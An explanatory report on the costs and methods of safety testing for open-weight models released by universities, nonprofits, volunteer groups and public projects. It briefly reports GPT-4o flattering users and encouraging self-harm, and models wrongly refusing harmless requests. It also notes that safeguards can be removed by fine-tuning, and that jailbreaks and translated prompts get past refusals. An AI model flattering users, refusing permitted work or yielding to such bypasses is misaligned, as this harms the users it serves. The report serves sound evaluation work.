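# Low-cost safety evaluations for open-weight AI models and the feasibility of external audits for non-commercial developers

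## What are open-weight models, and who develops them without selling them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies release most of the well-known ones, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Universities, nonprofit institutes, volunteer groups and publicly funded consortia also release them, without selling them. A safety evaluation tests, under stated conditions, whether a model can do or tends to do harmful things, such as giving working help with a cyberattack or encouraging a distressed user to self-harm. The largest AI companies employ teams for this work and also bring in outside testers, but few non-commercial developers have a budget for outside testing.

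### Weights, training and release

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are usually billions of numbers. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The program repeats this over trillions of words. This first stage, called pretraining, is long and expensive, and it gives the model most of its knowledge.

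Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. It requires little data and computing power compared with pretraining, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*, so outsiders who have the weights can often do it too. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and further fine-tuning can overwrite it.

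An open-weight model is released when its weights become publicly downloadable, usually as files on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. A closed model stays on servers that its owner controls, and people use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared what researchers do with each kind. It examined 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the uses into eight types. Five of the eight, such as compressing a model or combining it with another, are possible only with the weights. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internals mostly require them too. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompting, which means typing inputs and reading the outputs.

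Downloading the files is free, but running them takes hardware. Most of the models in that study have 7 to 70 billion parameters and fit on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, or on a small cluster. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight high-end GPUs, which Solaiman and colleagues priced at about $200,000 in early 2025. An outside tester of a model that size has to buy or rent the chips, or pay someone who runs the model.

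"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". An open-source model also comes with its code, an adequate account of its training data and a permissive licence. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Non-commercial developers disclose more. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gave the volunteer-founded group EleutherAI and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI as examples of developers that publish data and code along with the weights. Testers can then search the training data for dangerous material instead of inferring its presence from the model's answers.

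### What open weights change for testing

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version excessively flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could delete the files from Hugging Face, but every existing copy would still work. Finding a serious problem in an open-weight model is therefore far more useful the week before release than the week after.

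Users can also remove the safeguards. Many companies add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Safeguards that the developer trained into the weights take slightly more effort to remove. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable them. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken safeguards. Any safeguard gives way with enough data and fine-tuning, so developers can only hope to make removal onerous. A test of the model as released therefore measures how it will behave for ordinary users, but may badly understate what a determined user can get it to do.

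The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it on other people's computers. The owner of a closed model sees the requests coming in, so it can look for patterns of misuse and shut accounts. Many users of open-weight models rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor its own customers, but someone with bad intentions has a strong reason to avoid a host. Open-weight developers therefore mostly cannot use monitoring to catch what their tests missed, as closed-model companies can.

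The fourth difference makes outside testing easier. The owner of a closed model decides who gets access and in what form. Researchers who probe closed models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). With open weights, outsiders can run any tests they like, including ones that alter the model, as often as they can pay for the computing. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says independent researchers have used its open models and data to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. But outsiders have no obligation to test a model, and unless the developer shares early copies, they can start only at release, when it is too late to withhold the model.

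The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla. Those leading open models come from companies. Models from non-commercial developers are usually weaker, which makes releasing them less risky, at least for dangers that grow with capability.

### Release and deployment

A model is deployed when a product or service built on it goes into use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as deploying an AI system when it makes the system available for direct, economically relevant use, whether or not it trained the model. The developer and deployer of a closed model are often the same company, so the distinction matters little there, but the developers and deployers of open models often don't know each other.

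Testing an open-weight model before deployment may come too late to prevent some harms, because the weights may already be public. Suppose a university laboratory puts a model's weights online in March. A firm that sells software to clinics builds a patient-advice chatbot on that model, tests it in August, and plans to launch it in September. If the test turned up wrong advice about drug doses, the firm could fix or shelve the chatbot before it harmed any patient. If the test showed that the underlying model gives real help to someone making a toxin, the firm could refuse to use the model, but everyone who had downloaded it since March would still have it.

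### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect both what the work costs and what it can show. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Putting 500 dangerous questions to a model and counting the useful answers is an evaluation. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's statement that it removed virology papers from the training data. An audit is a larger undertaking in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An external audit is carried out by an independent body, which reports a conclusion.

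An auditor might therefore use a good score on a safety test as evidence, but the score is not itself an audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly distinguishes tests, which produce evidence about what a model does, from audits, which check a claim that someone is already making. A small developer, such as a volunteer group, that has published a model without a safety policy gives an auditor few claims to check. The auditor can use outside standards instead, as Brundage and colleagues recommend when a company's own claims are trivial. However, they designed their scheme for leading companies with closed models and accept that only part of it applies to open weights. Much of the scheme concerns how to let auditors see confidential material safely. An open-weight developer has already published the most closely guarded item, the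 weights, though its records and internal decisions may still be private.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates first-party evaluation by the developer's own staff, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by independent outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says third parties are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and are free of commercial ties to the developer. Sources classify auditors paid by the developer differently. *FLARE-AI* counts contracted evaluators as second parties, while Brundage and colleagues treat paid auditors as third parties if there are strong safeguards for their independence, and also call for exploring other ways of paying them. Most of the rules in the twenty-jurisdiction study provide for first-party evaluation. Of its 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 90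 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice.

### Four kinds of non-commercial developer

Companies dominate open-model development less than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of activity on Hugging Face, found that industry's share of model development fell from 70% before 2022 to 37%, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. The share from universities and nonprofits held steady. The figures cover curating models as well as developing them, so many of the unaffiliated users are probably adapting other people's models. Organisations that train a model from scratch and give it away are a much smaller group, and their resources vary enormously.

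**University laboratories** train models for research and teaching, with academic staff, students and whatever computing power they can get. The Institute of Foundation Models is one of the better-supplied laboratories. It is part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019. In September 2026 the institute released six models with their training data and code (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Few academic groups have that kind of state support. Computing power is heavily concentrated in industry, and Solaiman and colleagues name academia among the groups this can put at a disadvantage.

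**Volunteer collectives** have no employer and often no fixed membership. EleutherAI began as one in July 2020, when a group of mostly software engineers and hobbyists set out to build a public counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. The project ran entirely on a public Discord server, where anyone could join and nobody drew direct pay (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). Companies and individual donors supplied computing and money. The group released a 20-billion-parameter model, at that time the largest English language model available to the public. EleutherAI has since set up a nonprofit institute, but its early years remain the best-documented case of a volunteer collective. Its weak point was that volunteers lost interest, delivered late or did not deliver at all. Safety testing, which is slow and repetitive, would probably have had the same problem.

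**Nonprofit institutes** have salaried staff and rely on philanthropy and grants. The most prominent is Ai2, in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. According to GeekWire, in March 2026 it had about 200 people and major funding from the Fund for Science and Technology, an Allen entity. Ai2 also leads a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science, to which the US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million. In late November 2026 it released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for studying how abilities develop during training.

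Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were plainly far from the frontier in performance, even compared with others of similar size. Ai2's chief executive left in March 2026, and the board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." GeekWire later reported that Microsoft had hired the departing chief executive and some of the institute's top researchers.

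**Publicly funded national projects** pool staff from several institutions and run on state supercomputers, with public money paying for both the staff and the machines. In Switzerland, a public consortium of the two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The consortium released the weights, the data and the training code, and Mozilla cites the model as an example of AI a country can own. Unlike a group of volunteers on a chat server, a project like this has permanent institutions that a regulator or an auditor can write to.

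"Non-commercial" covers both a $152 million programme and a group with no payroll, and a testing bill that the first could absorb might stop the second from releasing anything. Only the developer is certain to have the model before release, when a finding can still prevent harm, but it may be the party least able to pay for testing. A company that deploys the model later may have the money and a concrete use to test, but by then copies are already in circulation. Independent researchers can test the model without anyone's permission, but they usually have no funding to do so. This leaves open who should test these models, when, and at whose expense.

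## What does a safety evaluation cost, and how far can the cost be cut?

The cost of a safety evaluation has the same parts whether a large company or a volunteer group is paying:

cost = items × repeats × (running cost per item + grading cost per item) + set-up labour + expert time

Items are the individual questions or problems in the test, and repeats are the number of attempts the model gets at each one. Repeats are needed because a language model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse the same dangerous request nine times and then give a useful answer. The number of trials is the number of items multiplied by the number of repeats. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repeats, which takes a million trials for a single model.

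The running cost is the price of getting one answer from the model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access through an API charge per million tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices of $15 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The developer of an open-weight model instead pays for GPU time by the hour.

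Multiple-choice answers cost almost nothing to grade, since a program can compare them with a key. Free-text answers need a reader who can tell working instructions from vague ones, and evaluators usually use another language model, called a judge. The choice of judge can change the grading cost about fiftyfold. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of models that judge long videos, grading the same 630 pairs cost $82 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.69 with a small open-weight model on a rented GPU. A cheaper judge is useful only if its verdicts match those of careful human graders, which a team can check on a sample of answers.

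Grading a model's output can cost more than generating it. *GISTBench* (2026) measures how well models work out people's interests from their activity. Running the benchmark on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes 54 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU, and grading the output takes another 108. At $2.50 per H100-hour, the rate assumed in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the total is about $405, two thirds of it for grading.

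Set-up labour is the work of getting a test to run correctly on a particular model. Agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or command line to carry out multi-step tasks, require the most. Setting up one agent benchmark, a standard test with fixed tasks, could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that reduced the time to hours. Mistakes also add to costs. The same team had to discard results it had already paid for after finding that one of its agents had been run with leaked test data.

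Teams pay experts for judgements that a program or a generalist can't make, such as whether a laboratory protocol would work. The experts write questions, check the judge's verdicts and sometimes take the test themselves for comparison. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill from the evaluation group METR, used 71 attempts by human experts. A team can avoid most of this expense by reusing a published test. If it commissions an outside auditor, it also pays the auditor's fees.

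Suppose a university group puts 500 dangerous questions to its model five times each. Each trial costs 0.2 cents to run and one cent to grade, so the 2,500 trials cost $30. If set-up takes a week of a researcher's time, at $2,000 a week, it costs more than sixty times as much as the trials. For short question sets, running fewer trials therefore saves very little, and a test that works on the first day saves more than a clever sampling method. Trials make up most of the cost when each one is long, when grading is expensive, or when the developer repeats the whole test on many versions of a model during training.

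### What evaluations have cost in practice

The best-known early figures come from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite of 42 scenarios that Stanford University released in 2022. According to Hugging Face, fees for commercial models ran from $85 to $10,926 per model, and open models took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours each. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000. Those models are now obsolete, but large question suites still cost a meaningful amount to run. *MedHELM* (2025) estimated upper limits of about $805 to $1,806 per model for its 35 medical benchmarks at May 2025 prices, including fees for the models that graded answers.

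Agent tests cost more because a single trial can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single task in the leaderboard's software-repair test cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. One full run of GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost as much as $2,829. Spending more didn't reliably produce better results. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%.

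The $40,000 mostly paid for one attempt at each task by each agent. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would bring the total to about $320,000. Results from single attempts can be very misleading. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed on all eight runs. Repeats matter for safety both because a safeguard has to hold every time and because someone trying to misuse a model may need it to succeed only once.

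HELM and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mainly measure general ability, and the leaderboard leaves out cybersecurity. Their costs are still a reasonable guide, because tests of dangerous capability also use sets of questions and multi-step tasks. A non-commercial developer testing one small model on its own GPUs would have running costs near the bottom of these ranges, though it might still need an expensive judge.

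The price of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, that it drops about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. For a given level of performance, the decline slows over time, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later.

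A small developer benefits from falling AI prices mainly through its judge, the model that grades the answers, because it can switch to a cheaper judge of the same quality every few months. The model being tested stays the same size, so the cost of running it falls mainly with the price of hardware. That price falls more slowly. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI has been getting cheaper six times faster than computing has. Few non-commercial developers build models that need testing for the newest abilities, which remains expensive because models do better the longer they run. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Cottier suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year.

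### Three ways to run fewer trials

Coarse-to-fine testing starts every model on a small test and gives only some of them a larger one. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, designed a version for HELM called Flash-HELM. Its purpose is to find where a new model ranks among those already tested. They reasoned that the exact place matters near the top of a ranking, while nobody much cares whether a poor model comes 31st or 33rd. The procedure works like this:

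1. Run the new model on a sample of 20 examples and compute a provisional rank.
2. Allow for the known error of so small a sample, to get the best rank the model could plausibly deserve.
3. If even that rank falls in a tier where a rough answer is good enough, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise repeat with samples of 50, 200 and 1,000, and finally with the whole benchmark.

Suppose the smallest sample ranks a model 30th, with an error of up to four places. Its true rank is 26th at best, which is still in the bottom tier, so testing stops. A model ranked eighth goes on to the next round. On seven models that Perlitz and colleagues had not used to design the method, the ranks were close to those from full HELM, with up to 200 times less computing.

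Perlitz and colleagues also found that removing whole datasets from HELM made its rankings much less reliable, but removing examples from within each dataset did little harm. So a safety team short of money should probably ask fewer questions about each hazard instead of dropping some hazards altogether. For a fixed number of trials, the researchers got more reliable results by spreading the trials over many combinations of question and prompt than by testing each question with every prompt.

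Another approach is to choose the most informative questions. It relies on item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α measures how strongly the answer depends on ability. Take α = 1 and a model of ability 2. It has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. A question that nearly every model gets right, or nearly every model gets wrong, does little to distinguish between them.

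Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used a version in which ability has several dimensions, so that a model can be good at law and bad at algebra. They estimated α and β for every question from the right and wrong answers of models that others had already tested, 395 of them for one popular leaderboard. They then grouped questions with similar values, picked one from each group to represent the rest, and weighted it by the size of its group. A new model answers only the chosen questions. Its answers give an estimate of θ, which the formula uses to predict how the model would do on the remaining questions. A final step combines this prediction with the weighted score.

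Using earlier models' results to choose questions cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from about 14,000 questions to 100. The average error was about two percentage points, and the error was almost never above four. A random sample of 100 questions would miss a score near 50% by about four points on average. The chosen questions do better because the earlier models' results add information to the 100 new answers. The same approach cut the six-part Open LLM Leaderboard from 29,000 questions to 180.

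The method relies on those earlier results, which is a weakness because hundreds of models may not have answered a new set of questions about, say, synthesising toxins. Maia Polo and colleagues also expect larger errors after sudden jumps in ability, and for models that fail easy questions while answering hard ones. A model specially trained on dangerous material might show this last pattern.

Adaptive stopping needs no earlier results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a free tool for it, optstop, which Pilditch's paper describes. An evaluator sets a precision target, such as a range of five percentage points that contains the true score with 97% probability. The evaluator must also shuffle the items, because Inspect, the AISI testing software that optstop plugs into, doesn't do so by default. Optstop recalculates the range as results come in, and testing stops once the range is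 narrow enough, or once it has stopped shrinking and more trials would add little. The software applies this rule to repeats of a single item and to groups of items, so the remaining budget can go to whatever is still uncertain.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings that combined three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had 200 items or slightly fewer, each repeated ten times, for about 2,000 planned trials. Optstop would have made 57% to 97% of those trials unnecessary. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Scoring on a continuous scale saved the most trials, about 95% on average, compared with 73% for pass-or-fail scoring, because a single pass or fail gives little information. A team therefore learns more from each trial if it can grade how complete a dangerous answer is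 instead of only marking it harmful or harmless.

These savings depend on a generous starting plan. Someone who had planned to ask 200 questions once each would save much less, and a test already cut to 100 well-chosen questions leaves little room for savings from stopping early. Stopping early is also riskier when success is rare, because the one success that matters may not have happened yet. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the range by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target in effect becomes a one-point target. None of the nine main settings triggered this safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch also tested it separately. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that new users first apply the tool to a finished evaluation to see whether it would have reached the same result.

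### Why agent tests shrink less

Question sets can be made 100 to 200 times smaller and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent tests, Hugging Face puts the best available reduction at 2 to 3.5 times. That figure comes from Ndzomga's method, which keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, making the tests about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller.

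Agent benchmarks can't be cut as far as question sets, partly because they have fewer tasks to begin with. Cutting 14,000 questions by a factor of 140 leaves 100. Most of the agent benchmarks that Ndzomga studied have between 45 and 307 tasks, so the same factor would leave two tasks or fewer. Each task is also long and expensive, so even a heavily reduced agent test can cost more than a complete question set.

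Agent tasks also have less in common with one another. The average correlation between tasks, across agents, ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, where 1 means that the same agents succeed and fail on both tasks. One task therefore can't stand in for many others the way a well-chosen exam question can. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and controls when it retries, so the results of old agents on old scaffolds are a poor guide to how a new agent will score on a new scaffold.

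Ndzomga's method also needs five to ten agents to have run the full benchmark first. That suits a public leaderboard that tests new agents every week. A volunteer group testing a single model on a new benchmark would spend more on those full runs than it would save, unless someone had already published results for individual tasks.

Sharing results would remove some of that cost. Laboratories, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same model on the same test, because most of them publish only a final score. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, gives evaluators a common format for recording a model's individual answers and the test settings, with tools that convert the output of popular testing software into that format. Hugging Face, which hosts the collected results, argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all methods of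 shrinking tests combined.

For a non-commercial developer, such a collection could supply the earlier answers that item response theory requires and other models' scores for comparison, but it wouldn't include answers from a model that nobody has tested. It helps only if the settings match, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some hosting companies change the model behind an address without notice.

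### How much a small sample can show

A test score estimates how the model would do on all questions of that kind. For n independent items and a true success rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. With a score of 50% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or five percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Because the number of items is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

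When a test produces no harmful answers, the formula above fails because it gives a margin of error of zero. A better approach is to calculate how high the true rate could be while still plausibly producing that result. If each trial has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result from 300 trials is still compatible with a true rate near 1%. For any clean result, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

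| Independent trials | Margin on a score of 50% | Highest plausible rate after no harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 points | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 0.03% |

A 1% rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests may be tolerable for some harms and disastrous for others. Over a million such requests, it means 10,000 harmful answers. A persistent user who makes 100 independent attempts at a request, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With an open-weight model on their own computer, they can make those attempts without anyone noticing or closing their account.

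These figures also hold only if the trials are independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 trials but covers only 30 questions. If the model refuses every time, the repeats show that those refusals are stable but reveal little about how it would handle the thousands of requests the team didn't think of. Once a few repeats have shown how much the answers vary, new questions are usually more informative than further repeats. Even 10,000 ordinary questions can miss a weakness that an attacker would look for, because attackers choose their wording deliberately.

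### Rankings and danger thresholds

Flash-HELM and Ndzomga's filter both aim to rank models correctly. A developer deciding whether to release a model may instead want to know whether it can do a particular dangerous thing. Knowing that the model ranks fourth doesn't answer that, because all of the top ten might be able to do it, or none.

In Ndzomga's results, the best selection method for each benchmark ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full test, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much worse, explaining 90% of the variation between agents under the easiest conditions and 54% under the hardest. Ndzomga therefore calls the method inappropriate for claims about absolute capability.

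This is a bigger problem for safety evaluations because the filter removes the hardest tasks. Almost every agent fails these tasks, so they contribute little to a ranking, and Ndzomga found that dropping them improved the ranking. In a test of cyberattack skills, however, the hardest tasks may be the ones that would cause serious damage. If a new model were the first to solve one, a test without those tasks would miss it.

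*tinyBenchmarks* estimates the score itself, so it is better suited to thresholds, at least for question sets with plenty of earlier results. However, an estimate close to the threshold still leaves doubt about which side the model falls on. If a developer had decided to withhold any model that scored above 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge, they could skip the full test after a shortened test gave 45%, but would need to run it after a result of 58%. Running the shortened test first is a sensible way to save money, as long as the developer writes down in advance which results will trigger a full test.

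Running every task doesn't guarantee a meaningful absolute score either. Ndzomga cites a review that found serious flaws in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks, such as tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench.

Rankings are still useful in release decisions because developers often care about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. If a university's model does clearly worse on a test of dangerous knowledge than several open-weight models already available, its release probably adds little danger of that kind. This comparison doesn't require an exact score, but the test must include the hardest tasks. The comparison is also less reliable for specialised models, since a model trained on virology papers could rank low overall and still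 be the best available at one dangerous task.

### How token limits understate capability

Limiting how long an agent can work is an easy way to save money, since the running cost rises with every token, but it can also make a capable model look harmless. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only when allowed 10 million tokens or more per task, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. AISI estimates that one simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

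AISI also estimated the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest and hardest ones first. A model that fails near the limit may therefore only have run out of tokens.

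Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. A small team can therefore set tight token limits on many question-based tests and save its money for cybersecurity and programming tasks.

The cost of generous token limits depends on the model. At the September 2025 prices listed by Kapoor and colleagues, an attempt that uses 50 million input tokens would cost $5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $750 with Claude Opus 4.1, before output charges. A hundred attempts would cost $500 or $75,000. A developer running a small model on its own hardware should pay closer to the lower figure, and could afford long attempts on at least a few of the hardest tasks.

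A team can check whether a limit is too low by running those tasks at several budgets, such as 1, 5 and 25 million tokens. If success is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound, and the team should report it as one, along with the budget. If success has levelled off, more tokens probably won't raise the score, although prompts, tools or training that better draw out the model's abilities might. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the less capable models that most non-commercial developers release may level off at budgets their developers can afford.

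Adaptive stopping can offset some of the cost of long trials, because it reduces the number of trials without shortening any of them. Trial length matters especially for open-weight models, which stay in circulation for years while the price of running them falls. A run that is too expensive for a university laboratory at release may later be affordable for anyone who kept a copy of the weights.

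## Which safety evaluations can a small team run itself?

A small team can test its own model for harmful answers, hazardous knowledge, bias, memorised personal data and misuse as an agent. Most of the software is free. For a small model, each test costs from a few dollars to a few hundred in computing and grading, and takes someone days or weeks.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. A virology exam measures ability, while counting how often a model refuses to explain bomb-making measures tendency. With open weights, anyone can train away a tendency to refuse, but adding missing knowledge takes suitable data and more skill. Refusal tests therefore mainly show how the model will respond to ordinary users, and ability tests give a better idea of what a determined user could get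 from it.

### Free tools and guides

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness runs a model on many published question sets. It works especially well for multiple-choice tests, because it can read the probability the model gives each option. Inspect, the AISI software, also handles free-text answers and agent tasks, and has a shared library of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate, which grades a chat model's answers in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

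*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 250 tools and resources for small and mid-sized developers, covering everything from choosing data to licensing a finished model. The list dates from March 2024, so newer tests have overtaken some of its entries, but its advice is still good. Developers should pick tests that match a model's intended use and likely misuse, and publish their test scripts, because small choices such as prompt wording can change the result. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 prominent language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that developers tended to keep their safety-testing code and data closed.

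### Harmful requests and needless refusals

In the most common safety test, a team sends a model a fixed list of dangerous requests and counts how often it complies. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests. AirBench has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026). A team also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones. XSTest is a free set of such requests.

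A judge model usually grades the answers. WildGuard, a free judge model described in Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), marks whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the tested model refused.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a safety evaluation suite that other teams could copy. The report, from the Institute of Foundation Models, a university laboratory in Abu Dhabi, covers six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The suite draws up to 200 prompts from each of 88 published tasks, 16,458 in all, and gives each prompt to the model once. A judge first identifies any harmful content in the answer, then compares the answer with the request. This order helps prevent the judge from marking a refusal as harmful because the request was alarming, or a harmful answer as safe because it opens with a disclaimer.

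A suite of this size is cheap to run on a small model. Judging by the institute's speed tests, its 7-billion-parameter model produces about 3,500 tokens a second on one H200 GPU when it handles 64 requests at once. If answers average 1,000 tokens, the suite takes about 80 minutes and costs less than $10. Grading at one cent an answer adds about $165.

A model can have a high average score and still have serious weaknesses. The institute's 375-billion-parameter model got perfect scores on two older sets of harmful requests, but only 0.705 on one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also declined about half of the harmless requests in two difficult sets. Its predecessor had the same average across the suite, 0.901, but resisted more jailbreaks and wrongly refused many more harmless requests. The suite also uses fixed prompts, whereas a real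 attacker would reword a request after a refusal.

Safety results in English may not hold in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that took two hours on one laptop. The check gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench set, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A free 1-billion-parameter model graded the answers and found none unsafe in English but some unsafe in each of the other five languages. The exact percentages are unreliable because each group had only 25 to 50 prompts, but the check needs so little time and hardware that a small team can run it in every language a model supports.

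### Proxy tests of hazardous knowledge

Proxy benchmarks test for safer, related knowledge that someone doing dangerous work would need. This avoids writing an answer key that is itself dangerous, such as a working nerve-agent recipe. The best-known free one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on hacking. LM Evaluation Harness takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so no judge is needed. Testing a 7-billion-parameter model should take under an hour on one GPU and cost a dollar or two.

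A model that scores little better on the chemistry questions than the 25% expected from guessing would probably be of little help to a would-be chemist. A high score shows background knowledge, but not the ability to work out why an experiment had failed or guide a novice through it. Multiple-choice questions are a particularly weak guide to hacking ability, since the skill lies in trying things on a real system.

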